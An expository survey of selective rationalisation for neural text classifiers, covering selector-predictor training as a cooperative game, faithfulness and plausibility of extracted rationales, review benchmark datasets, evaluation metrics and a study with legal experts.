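# Selecting short text rationales for classifiers: cooperative games and regularisation

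## What a selected rationale is, and the two ways of obtaining one

Selective rationalisation is a way of building text classifiers that give a rationale with every label. The rationale is a few words or phrases from the input that should show what the label is based on. A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Most are now neural networks, whose labels come without reasons. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed the scheme that most later work follows, in which one network selects words and a second network assigns the label from those words alone. They pointed to fields such as medicine, where predictions drive critical decisions and people must be able to check the basis for them. More recently, *MIL-BERT* (2026) applies the scheme to documents of any length, and Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn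 from A Rationalist*, apply it to film reviews and images.

A rationale in this sense consists only of words extracted from the input text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer the term "highlight" because "rationale" suggests a human intention behind the selection that the network may not have.

### The task

The text is a sequence of words x = (x₁, …, xₙ) with label y. A mask z has one number per word, with zᵢ = 1 if word i is selected and zᵢ = 0 if it is dropped, though some methods allow values in between. The rationale is the word-by-word product z ⊙ x, which leaves the selected words in place and blanks out the rest. The complement, (1 − z) ⊙ x, is the leftover text.

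Two networks do the work. The selector takes the whole text and produces the mask. The predictor takes the rationale and produces a label, so the system as a whole computes

ŷ = predictor(z ⊙ x), where z = selector(x).

The names vary widely between papers. The selector is often called a "generator" or an "extractor", and Lei and colleagues call the predictor an "encoder".

Lei and colleagues held that a rationale should be short and coherent, and that it should suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) wrote the sufficiency condition as p(y | rationale) = p(y | x), meaning that the label is exactly as predictable from the rationale as from the full text. They added that the complement, the text left out of the rationale, should not contain enough information to predict the label equally well. Much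 of the trouble with these systems arises because the training data contain only texts and labels, without marking which words belong in the rationale.

Beer reviews are a standard test case, because reviewers rate look, smell and taste separately while writing about all of them in one text. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a reviewer gave five stars for look, and the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Here is a shorter, invented review with a negative label for aroma:

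> Pours a clear gold. Smells of wet cardboard. The taste is acceptable.

If punctuation marks count as words, the review has fifteen positions, five to a sentence. Three possible rationales for the aroma label are:

| Rationale | Selected words | Mask | Sparsity (share selected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Smells of wet cardboard | 00000 11110 00000 | 4 of 15 |
| Useless | The | 00000 00000 10000 | 1 of 15 |
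| Overlong | clear gold. Smells of wet cardboard. The taste is acceptable | 00111 11111 11110 | 12 of 15 |

Someone who read only the first extract would rate the beer's smell poorly. The second extract contains no information about any beer. The third contains the evidence, but a reader cannot tell whether the label is based on the cardboard, the middling taste or the colour. Useless selections also occur in practice. One of the systems trained by Yu and colleagues selected a full stop, the word "looks", and the word "no" twice from a review that compared a beer's look to swamp water.

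### Faithfulness and plausibility

Calling the first rationale "good" combines two judgements that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue should be kept separate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's decision, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Suppose that most of the golden beers in the training data had poor marks for aroma, and that a classifier learned to assign a negative aroma label whenever the word "gold" occurs. The faithful rationale for that label is "gold", though any beer drinker would reject it as a reason. "Smells of wet cardboard" would be plausible but false, since the classifier would have assigned the same label to a golden beer that smelled of honey. Dai and Goebel give the medical example of a classifier of radiology reports that predicts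 cancer from the name of the hospital because the training data were biased. The hospital's name is a poor medical reason, but it is a faithful rationale, and it is more useful to a doctor than a plausible but false one because it shows that the prediction may be unreliable.

A convincing explanation is dangerous when it does not reflect how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual basis. They also warn that an explanation can help users without being faithful. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with such a system than without it, because nice-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the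 highlights are unrelated to how the system reached them.

Researchers disagree about how much plausibility should count. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, list a mismatch with human annotations among the common faults of these systems, because they think rationales are often most useful when they resemble what a person would mark. Dai and Goebel think agreement with people should not serve as an objective measure, and they score a system by its accuracy when it selects a fixed share of the words. Neither measure can establish what a model relied on. Dai and Goebel are right about the limits of human agreement, but they also acknowledge that a selector and a predictor can reach high accuracy through a private code, even under a word limit.

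### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

The phrase comes from Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. The argument behind it is that the selector picks some words, the system removes the rest, and the predictor computes the label from what is left, so even a complicated predictor has no other text to work with.

A heat map over a normal classifier can't offer this guarantee. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most current text classifiers, the internal vector at the position of "cardboard" may already contain information from every other word in the review, so a high weight there does not show that the word "cardboard" mattered. For the same reason, a builder has to apply the mask before the predictor mixes the words together. Dai and Goebel do this by replacing the vectors of unselected words with zeros at the input,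 before the predictor's other layers. Masking the outputs of a network that has already processed the full text would break the guarantee without any visible sign.

The construction therefore guarantees that the predictor received only the selected words. When a label is wrong, a developer can ask whether the selector chose the wrong part of the text or the predictor misclassified the right part, and the two faults need different repairs. Someone contesting a decision can object either to what the selector left out or to how the predictor classified the words it received.

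The guarantee does not extend to the selector, which reads the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the problem with an invented review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. A system wrongly labels the review negative and presents "disappointed" as its rationale. In the example, "Iran" is the stronger clue to a negative label in the training data, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But the selector was trained to imitate human rationales, and people avoid citing a country as a reason to dislike a film, so it responds to "Iran" by selecting "disappointed".

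It may seem odd that the weaker clue is enough for the predictor. But this selector passes on "disappointed" only in reviews where it has already settled on the negative label, and the predictor learns in training that the word, when it arrives, is a reliable sign. The guarantee holds throughout: the predictor used "disappointed" and nothing else. A reader would still come away with the wrong idea of why the review got its label. (In the extreme case, label leakage, the selector conveys the label through which words it picks, and what the words say hardly matters.)

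This is a thought experiment, but Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could spot such behaviour by watching a selector at work. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, they trained two systems, following designs from 2016 and 2019, on sentences from film reviews. They then replaced single words with near-synonyms and kept the cases in which the predicted label stayed the same. The selection still changed after 22.6% of these replacements in the 2016 design and 33.5% in the 2019 design. In the 2019 design, over 70% of the changes affected some word other than the replaced one.

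Next they showed graduate students with a knowledge of machine learning ten real selections, and asked them to match rationales to the original and altered versions of further sentences. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what guessing would give. Eighty answers about two older systems are limited evidence and could not rule out a slight ability to follow the selector, but they do count against assuming that a selector's reasons are obvious from its output. Zheng and colleagues say that a selector nobody understands leaves the user roughly where an ordinary black-box classifier would. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested like any other, and they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than treat it as something a model either has or lacks.

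### The game and the regulariser

When nobody has marked which words a selector should pick, one way to train it is to use the predictor's errors. The selector proposes a mask, the predictor assigns a label from the rationale, and training uses the error in that label to adjust both networks. If masks that select "Smells of wet cardboard" lead to correct aroma labels more often than masks that select "The", training makes the selector favour masks like the first. Yu and colleagues describe this as a cooperative game in which the two players share the goal of producing the correct label.

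Shapley values, which are also popular for explaining classifiers, come from game theory too, but they involve a different game, in which the players are the input words. The method divides the credit for a finished prediction among the words, according to how much each one changes the prediction when it joins various subsets of the others. The method is post-hoc, meaning it explains a classifier after training, and it doesn't train a selector. When Brinner and Zarrieß included it in their comparison, they ran it on a standard classifier, which took hundreds of passes through the network for each rationale. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), by the same two researchers, explains more broadly that rationale extraction trains a model to produce rationales and aims for extracts that people can read, whereas post-hoc methods often aim for mathematical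 measures of faithfulness.

The other source of guidance is a regulariser, a term in the training loss that penalises selections of an unwanted form, such as long or scattered ones. A hard limit on the number of selected words has a similar effect. Neither requires the label, and both constrain the form of a rationale but not its content.

The beer review shows why one source alone is not enough. A limit of four consecutive words allows "Smells of wet cardboard", but it also allows "The", and a penalty on length favours "The". By itself, the game does not keep the rationale short, because the overlong rationale and the entire review both support the correct label. A selector with no limit on length could therefore pass on the whole review.

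Most systems therefore combine cooperative training with regularisation. Lei and colleagues already combined prediction error and a penalty on long or fragmented selections in one loss. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes the standard set-up as cooperative training of the two networks, usually with added terms for compactness and coherence. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also adds a term for short and coherent selections to the prediction loss. Dai and Goebel penalise the squared gap between the number of selected words and a target.

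Researchers disagree about which part of the system should change when training goes wrong. Yu and colleagues changed the players by adding a third network, trained to predict the label from the words left out of the rationale. They trained the selector to make that network fail, which penalises it for leaving out "wet cardboard". Brinner and Zarrieß changed how the system controls the form of the selection. They found that strengthening the usual penalty on scattered words soon produced masks that selected every word or none, so they built the preference for longer passages into the formula that computes the mask.

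Some methods do without joint training. Jain and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier on full texts, use importance scores from it to choose the extracts, and then train a separate predictor on the extracts alone. The scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, because the guarantee concerns only the final predictor, which still receives nothing but the rationale. Brinner and Zarrieß go further and let the full-text classifier assign the label, training the mask to pick out the words that support its output. They argue that this makes the rationales faithful, because the mask explains the decision without influencing it. But a classifier that reads the whole review may have used any word in it, including "gold", so the mask's faithfulness is no longer guaranteed by construction and has to be measured.

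## Choosing the review data and scoring the rationales

Researchers need labelled texts to train a system and a way to tell good selections from bad ones. Most use online reviews for both, because the reviewers have already supplied ratings and ordinary readers can point to the words that bear on a rating.

### Beer and hotel reviews

Researchers usually take beer reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where drinkers rate beers. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) uses a subset of 220,000 reviews. Most later studies cover three aspects of a beer: appearance, aroma and palate (how it feels in the mouth). HotelReview, a similar collection, covers the location, service and cleanliness of hotels. Researchers train a separate system for each aspect, so the two collections provide six tasks.

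Each task has training reviews labelled positive or negative for the aspect, and a much smaller set in which people have highlighted the words that bear on that label. Researchers use the smaller set to score the finished system. The review counts in the table come from *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and the text lengths and highlighted shares come from *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025).

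| Task | Original training set (positive / negative) | Balanced training set (per label) | Highlighted set (positive / negative) | Average words in highlighted set | Share highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 202,385 / 12,897 | 16,891 | 923 / 13 | 126 | 18.5% |
| Beer aroma | 172,299 / 30,564 | 15,169 | 848 / 29 | 127 | 15.6% |
| Beer palate | 176,038 / 27,639 | 13,652 | 785 / 20 | 128 | 12.4% |
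| Hotel location | – | 7,236 | 104 / 96 | 155 | 8.5% |
| Hotel service | – | 50,742 | 101 / 99 | 152 | 11.5% |
| Hotel cleanliness | – | 75,049 | 99 / 101 | 147 | 8.9% |

In the original beer data, reviewers who like how a beer looks usually like how it smells too, so words about appearance help to predict the aroma label. A selector trained on these reviews can pick "ruby red-amber" as the rationale for a good aroma score and still get the label right. Lei and colleagues therefore prepared a decorrelated version, which Liu and colleagues describe as manually cleaned of the false clues in the raw reviews. Zhao and colleagues use the original to test whether a method can resist misleading correlations, and the decorrelated version to test whether it avoids uninformative words.

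The cleaning reduced the appearance training set from 215,282 reviews to 33,782 and changed its balance from 94% positive to an even split. Yet the decorrelated set has more negative appearance reviews (16,891) than the original training and development sets combined (14,215), so the two versions must differ in how researchers drew or labelled the reviews. The correlation between aspects is therefore only one of several possible reasons why a system might do better on one version than on the other.

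The highlighted beer reviews are still lopsided. Of the 936 for appearance, only 13 are negative, so a predictor that labelled every review positive would be right 98.6% of the time. Accuracy on this set mostly measures how often a system recognises praise. The hotel accuracies that Liu and colleagues report all fall on whole or half percentage points, which suggests that they come from the 200 highlighted reviews for each task. If the beer accuracies come from the highlighted reviews as well, then the 79.7% they report for a standard system that selects about 10% of the words is nearly 19 points worse than a constant answer. (That system learned from the balanced set, so nothing in its training favoured the positive label.)

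The imbalance can also hide bad rationales. If a selector found the right words in every positive appearance review and useless words in all 13 negative ones, its average agreement with the annotators would fall by little more than 1%. Scoring the negative reviews separately would show the fault, but with so few texts, a single review would change the success rate by almost eight percentage points. The hotel sets have about a hundred highlighted reviews for each label, so they are a much better check on how a system handles negative reviews. Liu and colleagues still treat them as supplementary material because nearly all earlier research used the beer reviews.

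### Film reviews

The movie-review collection consists of 2,000 texts with positive or negative labels and highlighted passages. It dates from 2007 and is now one of the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) built to compare rationale methods. They converted all seven to one format of text, label and human-marked snippets, and added annotations to many of them. According to Brinner and Zarrieß, the test reviews in the movie collection received more comprehensive highlights than the original ones. Comprehensive highlights matter for scoring because a system that correctly selects a passage the annotators skipped is marked wrong.

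Brinner and Zarrieß value the movie reviews because they are easy to classify. When a classifier can easily tell a positive review from a negative one, a mismatch between its rationale and the human highlights can't be attributed to a failure to understand the text. They also use a harder dataset of 954 scientific titles and abstracts from invasion biology, labelled by which of ten hypotheses each paper addresses. A text in this dataset can belong to several classes.

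IMDB is a larger set of film reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Dai and Goebel split the training half into 20,000 for training and 5,000 for development, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in every part. They cut each text to 256 tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes. The selector and predictor can't use a verdict that comes after that point. IMDB has no human highlights, so researchers can use it to test how accurate a system is with a given share of the words, but not whether people would have chosen the same ones.

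### Agreement with human highlights

Let H be the set of words that annotators highlighted in a review and R the set that the system selected. Suppose that H contains 20 words, R contains 15, and 12 words are in both.

| Score | Formula | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | shared words ÷ words in R | 12 / 15 = 0.80 |
| Recall | shared words ÷ words in H | 12 / 20 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.69 |
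| Overlap | shared words ÷ words in either set | 12 / 23 = 0.52 |

Precision is the share of the selected text that is in the human evidence, and recall is the share of the human evidence that the system selected. F1 combines them and is low if either is low. For a single pair of sets, overlap gives no information beyond F1 because it equals F1 / (2 − F1).

Overlap becomes useful when researchers apply it to whole passages, counting a selected passage as found if its overlap with a human one reaches a threshold, commonly one half. They then compute precision, recall and F1 over passages instead of words. If the 20 and the 15 words each form one unbroken passage, the overlap of 0.52 means the passage is found. With 11 shared words instead of 12, the overlap would be 11/24, or 0.46, and the passage would be missed, while word-level F1 would only fall from 0.69 to 0.63. A one-word difference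 can therefore change the passage score sharply, but this score also reflects whether the selected words are scattered, which word-level F1 does not. Fifteen isolated words and a fifteen-word phrase get the same word-level F1 if they share the same number of words with the highlights.

These scores depend heavily on how many words the system selects. Liu and colleagues trained a standard system following the 2016 design on the appearance reviews at three target lengths. The last column in the table below shows the best F1 any system could reach at each length if every review had the average 18.5% of its words highlighted.

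| Share selected | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | 69.3 | 37.6 | 48.8 | 71 |
| 19.8% | 69.8 | 74.6 | 72.1 | 97 |
| 30.4% | 52.9 | 86.7 | 65.7 | 76 |

Between the first and second rows, F1 rises by 23 points while precision barely changes, because the selector picked about twice as many words without getting better at picking relevant ones. Comparisons between methods should therefore use the same share of selected words. Random selection is a useful baseline. Selecting 20% of the words at random would give a precision of about 18.5, a recall of about 20 and an F1 of about 19.

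Small differences in F1 may also be due to chance. Liu and colleagues ran each text experiment with a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and argued that the many tasks and lengths made up for it. Dai and Goebel repeated every experiment with ten seeds, which is safer because it shows how much the results vary from seed to seed.

When a method scores each word instead of labelling it yes or no, researchers don't have to choose a rationale length. Brinner and Zarrieß report the area under the precision-recall curve. They lower the cut-off score step by step, record precision and recall at each step, and measure the area under the resulting curve. A method does well if it ranks the highlighted words above the others.

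The highlights follow conventions that a selector has no access to. In a beer review reproduced in *What made you do this?* (2018), annotators marked whole sentences as evidence for the aroma rating. A system that selected only "phenomenal" from a sentence about the beer's aroma would have perfect precision and very low recall, though most readers would accept the choice.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

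Scores of faithfulness use no human highlights. They compare the classifier's output on different parts of the same text. Let ŷ be the label that the classifier predicts from the full text x, and p(ŷ | …) the probability it assigns to that label. Then

sufficiency = p(ŷ | full text) − p(ŷ | rationale only)

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | full text) − p(ŷ | complement).

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the rationale alone should preserve the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the rationale should weaken it. If the predicted class has a probability of 0.92 on the full review, 0.88 on the rationale and 0.55 on the rest of the review, sufficiency is 0.04 and comprehensiveness is 0.37. With two classes, a probability of 0.55 still leads to the same label, so the rest of the review was enough to decide the case even though the comprehensiveness score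 looks large.

When a text is redundant, a rationale can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. *What made you do this?* identifies three non-overlapping groups of words in its example review, each sufficient by itself for the positive aroma prediction. A rationale containing only one group would have an excellent sufficiency score, but its comprehensiveness could be close to zero because the other two groups would still be in the complement. A poor comprehensiveness score may therefore mean that the selector missed the evidence, or only that the reviewer repeated it.

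Both scores also depend on the length of the rationale. The usual remedy is to compute them at several lengths and take the mean:

average sufficiency = (1/K) × Σₖ [p(ŷ | full text) − p(ŷ | top k% of words)],

where K is the number of lengths and the sum runs over them. Average comprehensiveness is the same with the top k% removed instead of kept. If the probability is 0.70 on the top 5% of words, 0.88 on the top 10% and 0.91 on the top 20%, the drops from 0.92 are 0.22, 0.04 and 0.01, and their mean is 0.09. This calculation needs a ranking of the words. A selector that produces only zeros and ones has a single length, so a builder would have to train it again for each target.

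Papers use the same names for different formulas. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, subtract the drop from 1, so that a higher sufficiency score is better, and treat a rise in probability as no change. They then rescale both scores by the drop that a completely blank text causes:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (drop on the rationale ÷ drop on blank text)

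normalised comprehensiveness = drop on the complement ÷ drop on blank text.

If the classifier assigns the label a probability of 0.50 when the text is blank, the largest expected drop in the worked case is 0.42, and the scores are 0.90 and 0.88. Rescaling makes sense because a drop of 0.04 matters more when the whole text raises the probability by only 0.10. But it fails if the classifier gives one label a high probability regardless of the text. With a blank-text probability of 0.90, the same formulas give −1 and 18.5. This could easily happen with a classifier trained on the original appearance reviews, 94% of which are positive.

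### Scoring with texts the classifier never met

Both scores require running the classifier on texts with words removed. An ordinary classifier trains on whole reviews, so a review with fifteen words missing is unlike anything in its training data, and those fifteen words on their own are even more unusual. When the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.55, the fall may come partly from the lost evidence and partly from the unfamiliar input. The deletion method may also matter. Dai and Goebel use zeros, while Brinner and Zarrieß blend the vectors of unselected words towards that of a filler token.

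Scoring random selections gives a rough idea of how much of a comprehensiveness score comes from deletion alone. In the experiments by Namazov and colleagues, random selections reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.45, more than half the 0.78 reached by the best method. Comprehensiveness scores are therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline.

Systems trained as a cooperative game have the reverse problem. Their predictor is trained only on rationales, so the full review is the unfamiliar input. In the worked case, this makes the 0.92 doubtful, and both scores are calculated from it.

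One answer is remove and retrain (ROAR), which Namazov and colleagues use. They mask the highest-scoring k% of words in every training and test text, train a new classifier on the remaining words, and record how far its performance falls as k increases. A good method should cause a steep early fall because it removes the most useful words first. Every method masks the same share of words, so differences in length no longer distort the comparison, and the new classifier has trained on masked texts.

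Retraining has its own drawbacks. It requires training a new classifier for every method and every value of k, and the results describe those new classifiers rather than the one whose decisions needed explaining. If a review repeats its praise three times, a new classifier can also learn from whichever copies remain.

A retrained predictor can also learn chance patterns in its training set. Liu and colleagues had a selector pick 10% of the words in beer reviews without using the aroma label, then trained a predictor on these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was right only about 58% of the time when given the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain very little about aroma. The 58% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the full-text predictor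 had not been trained on fragments and might have failed on informative ones as well. More convincingly, the predictor trained on fragments did not generalise well to new reviews, so its high accuracy must have come largely from chance patterns. Any score based on retraining should therefore be measured on texts that the new classifier has not trained on.

DeYoung and colleagues themselves call the ERASER scores reasonable ways of comparing specific aspects of interpretability, and say that measuring faithfulness needs more research.

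### The dispute over human highlights

The hospital example from Dai and Goebel shows how human highlights can penalise a truthful rationale. If doctors had highlighted the symptoms in the radiology reports, a rationale containing only the hospital's name would have a precision, recall and F1 of zero, while a selector that hid the bias by picking the symptoms would get perfect scores. Dai and Goebel add that highlights are expensive to collect, and that a model might find patterns that people don't know about and so couldn't highlight.

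The strongest reason to keep human highlights is that accuracy, the measure Dai and Goebel prefer, misses some absurd failures. In an example that Liu and colleagues admit to cherry-picking, a beer review begins "murky, semi-opaque honey" and has a positive label for appearance. Their standard system predicted the label correctly but selected only a full stop. This selection scored perfectly on accuracy and brevity, yet it had no overlap with the words about the beer's look that annotators had highlighted. For this reason Liu and colleagues judge systems mainly by their overlap with human highlights.

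Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a rationale should explain. Liu and colleagues want it to explain the connection between a text and its label, regardless of which model makes the prediction. For that purpose, a careful reader's highlights are a reasonable substitute for the evidence, at least on an easy task with cleaned data. Dai and Goebel also want to find what matters in the training data, but they accept any feature that predicts the label there, including the hospital's name. An auditor checking a model for bias also needs to know about such features, and human highlights can be misleading for that purpose.

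How much a low F1 means therefore depends on the data. On the decorrelated beer reviews, where the main false clues are gone and praise is easy to tell from criticism, a low F1 is good evidence that the selector has gone wrong. On the original beer reviews, a selector that picks words about colour for the aroma label would score just as low, but it may be selecting exactly the words its predictor relies on.

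Dai and Goebel, by contrast, allow that agreement with people can be somewhat useful, since human knowledge partly matches the patterns in the data. They call studies of whether people can use the rationales a valuable step. They also say that the quality of rationales is inherently difficult to confirm on real data when nobody knows which features truly matter.

### Legal experts as judges

In 2026, Namazov and colleagues ran a study of this kind with lawyers instead of general readers. They used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and a classifier predicted from the facts of each case whether the Court had found a violation.

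Namazov and colleagues first had to repair the data. In the training part of one earlier dataset, 3,549 cases were labelled "no violation", but only 652 were real findings of no violation. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the Court never decided whether anyone's rights had been violated. With a legal expert's help, they built a new collection of 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, and drew a balanced subset with 1,573 of each. They trained a version of LEGAL-BERT, a language model for legal text, which reached an F1 of 0.77 in predicting outcomes.

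They then extracted rationales from this full-text classifier with two methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC, by Brinner and Zarrieß, searches for the best mask for each text separately. ISR runs seven word-scoring methods on a text and keeps the selection whose masking changes the classifier's output most. Namazov and colleagues allowed ISR to extract several passages per case, each at least five tokens long.

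The experts reviewed ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A highlighted the passages that supported a violation, knowing which right was at issue and that the Court had found a violation, but without access to the Court's reasoning. Expert B then received only the extracted passages, in thirty documents, with ten each from MaRC, ISR and Expert A. For each document, Expert B decided whether the passages together supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. Four legal experts had used twelve pilot decisions to develop the guidelines for these judgements.

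Expert B found that the ISR rationales failed both tests in nine cases out of ten, and the MaRC rationales in seven. Many were broken snippets such as "stated that, based", bare dates or strings of case numbers. Others broke off just before or after the words that mattered. Expert A had marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the order of events intact. Expert A's 91 passages still used less text than MaRC's 168, with 3,959 tokens compared with 5,183.

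The automatic scores show a different pattern. The F1 column in the table below shows how well the classifier predicted outcomes from the rationales alone. Its F1 on the full texts was 0.77. "Attention" means choosing words by the classifier's attention weights.

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 from rationales alone | Cases failing both expert tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
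| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | – |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | – |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC leads on both measures of faithfulness. Attention is no better than random on either, although the classifier predicts outcomes almost as well from the text attention selects as from the full texts. Remove and retrain ranks the methods differently, with attention first and ISR ahead of MaRC. Namazov and colleagues describe the rationales as unconvincing to lawyers despite strong faithfulness scores, but this fits MaRC better than ISR, whose sufficiency was barely above chance.

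The experts may therefore have been rejecting what the classifier had learned, or the extraction methods may have picked the wrong words. If the classifier really relied on dates and fragments, the rationales were faithful and it had learned little law. Telling which happened would take a trustworthy measure of faithfulness, and the measures in this study rank different methods best. The difference hardly matters to a court, which could not justify a decision in either case, but a builder needs to know whether to improve the classifier or the extraction method.

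The sample is small, with only ten cases, all with a violation, and one expert giving the verdicts. Namazov and colleagues say that the cost, thousands of euros, ruled out more. In an earlier round, several experts judged single passages from five other cases. Their agreement was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so another lawyer might have given somewhat different answers. Expert B could probably also tell which rationales came from the machine, because in the examples that Namazov and colleagues print, the machine's passages are in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while Expert A's are normal text. This may have made the machine's rationales look worse, though a fragment like "stated that, based" would have been a poor rationale even with tidier formatting.

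Because experts are expensive, Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could take Expert B's place. Llama 3.1 did best, with a kappa of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemma 2 and Mixtral did worse, and the models often disagreed with one another. All three are open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, chosen so that others could repeat the work. Because of their age, the result is weak evidence of how the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

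## Training a selector and a predictor together as a cooperative game

When the training reviews have no highlights, the selector has to learn from the errors of a predictor that is still learning. The 2016 system by Lei and colleagues is trained this way.

### The 2016 procedure

For each training review, Lei and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. The selector processes the whole review and gives each word i a probability pᵢ of being kept.
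2. The program samples a mask z from these probabilities, so each zᵢ is 0 or 1.
3. The predictor computes a rating from the kept words, z ⊙ x.
4. The program computes the cost of this mask.
5. Both networks adjust their parameters to lower the expected cost.

The cost of a mask is

cost(z, x, y) = (predictor(z ⊙ x) − y)² + λ₁ Σᵢ zᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|.

The first term is the prediction error. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, so scattered words get a larger penalty than adjacent ones. With λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.04, the penalty for the phrase "Smells of wet cardboard" is 0.16, while the penalty for four isolated words from the middle of the review would be 0.40.

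Lei and colleagues built two selectors. One draws each word independently, given the text. The other is recurrent and takes its earlier draws into account, so it can finish a phrase it has begun or avoid picking the same word twice.

The expected cost is the average over all possible masks, weighted by their probabilities. The running example, a review with fifteen positions, has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 masks, and a beer review of average length (145 words) has about 4 × 10⁴³. That is too many to sum over, so the program samples a few masks and uses those instead.

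In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov give the procedure a probabilistic reading. If the prediction term is the log-probability of the correct label, then training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability that the whole system assigns to that label:

log E[p(y | x, z)] ≥ E[log p(y | x, z)].

Suppose the selector samples two masks with equal probability, and the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 with one mask and 0.5 with the other. The log of the average probability is log 0.65 = −0.43, and the average of the log probabilities is −0.46. The two are equal when every sampled mask gives the same probability, so the average log probability slightly penalises a selector that mixes good and bad masks.

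### What the loss measures

Later papers justify the game by a criterion called maximum mutual information. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) describes it as a search for the part of the input that best predicts the label. Write Z for the rationale and Y for the label. The mutual information between them is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading anything, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. H(Y) depends only on the data. Maximising the mutual information is therefore the same as minimising H(Y | Z), as Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, set out.

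Computing H(Y | Z) would require the true probability of each label given each rationale, which nobody has. Systems use the predictor's cross-entropy instead, which is the average of −log p̂(y | z), where p̂ is the predictor's probability. *Breaking Free from MMI* splits it into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y | Z) + KL(true probabilities ‖ predictor's probabilities).

The KL divergence is zero when the predictor's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise, so cross-entropy equals the remaining uncertainty for an ideal predictor and exceeds it for any other. According to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), if both networks are flexible enough, the best solution of the game also maximises the mutual information. Training may stop at a worse solution.

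Before training reaches that point, cross-entropy measures how much information the current predictor can extract from a rationale, which may be much less than the rationale contains. Suppose one way of selecting leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about a balanced binary label, but the predictor has trained on few such extracts and its cross-entropy on them is 0.9 bits. Another way leaves 0.6 bits, and the predictor already achieves a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits. The second has the lower loss, although the first contains twice as much information about the label.

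The size of a cross-entropy also depends on the balance of labels. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, H(Y) is 1 bit, so a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits means the rationales convey at least 0.7 bits about the label. In the original appearance reviews, 94% of which are positive, H(Y) is only 0.33 bits, so the same cross-entropy would mean the predictor had learned almost nothing from the text. This calculation works because label counts give H(Y) directly. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) points out that if both entropies had to be estimated by cross-entropy, their difference would be neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

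The inequality also applies only to new reviews, because a predictor can memorise the training reviews and push its loss on them below H(Y | Z). This is how the uninformative aroma fragments from the previous section could still yield high training accuracy. Mutual information does not distinguish words that give the reason for a label from words that merely correlate with it, such as colour words that help to predict an aroma label.

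The 2016 loss fits this reading only loosely, because it uses squared error on a rating. With an ideal predictor, squared error measures the variance of ratings among reviews with the same rationale, not their entropy.

### Why a sampled mask blocks the gradient

Neural networks learn by back-propagation, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. This works for the predictor because, for a given mask, its output changes smoothly with its parameters. But the selector's parameters affect the loss only through the mask, which does not change smoothly.

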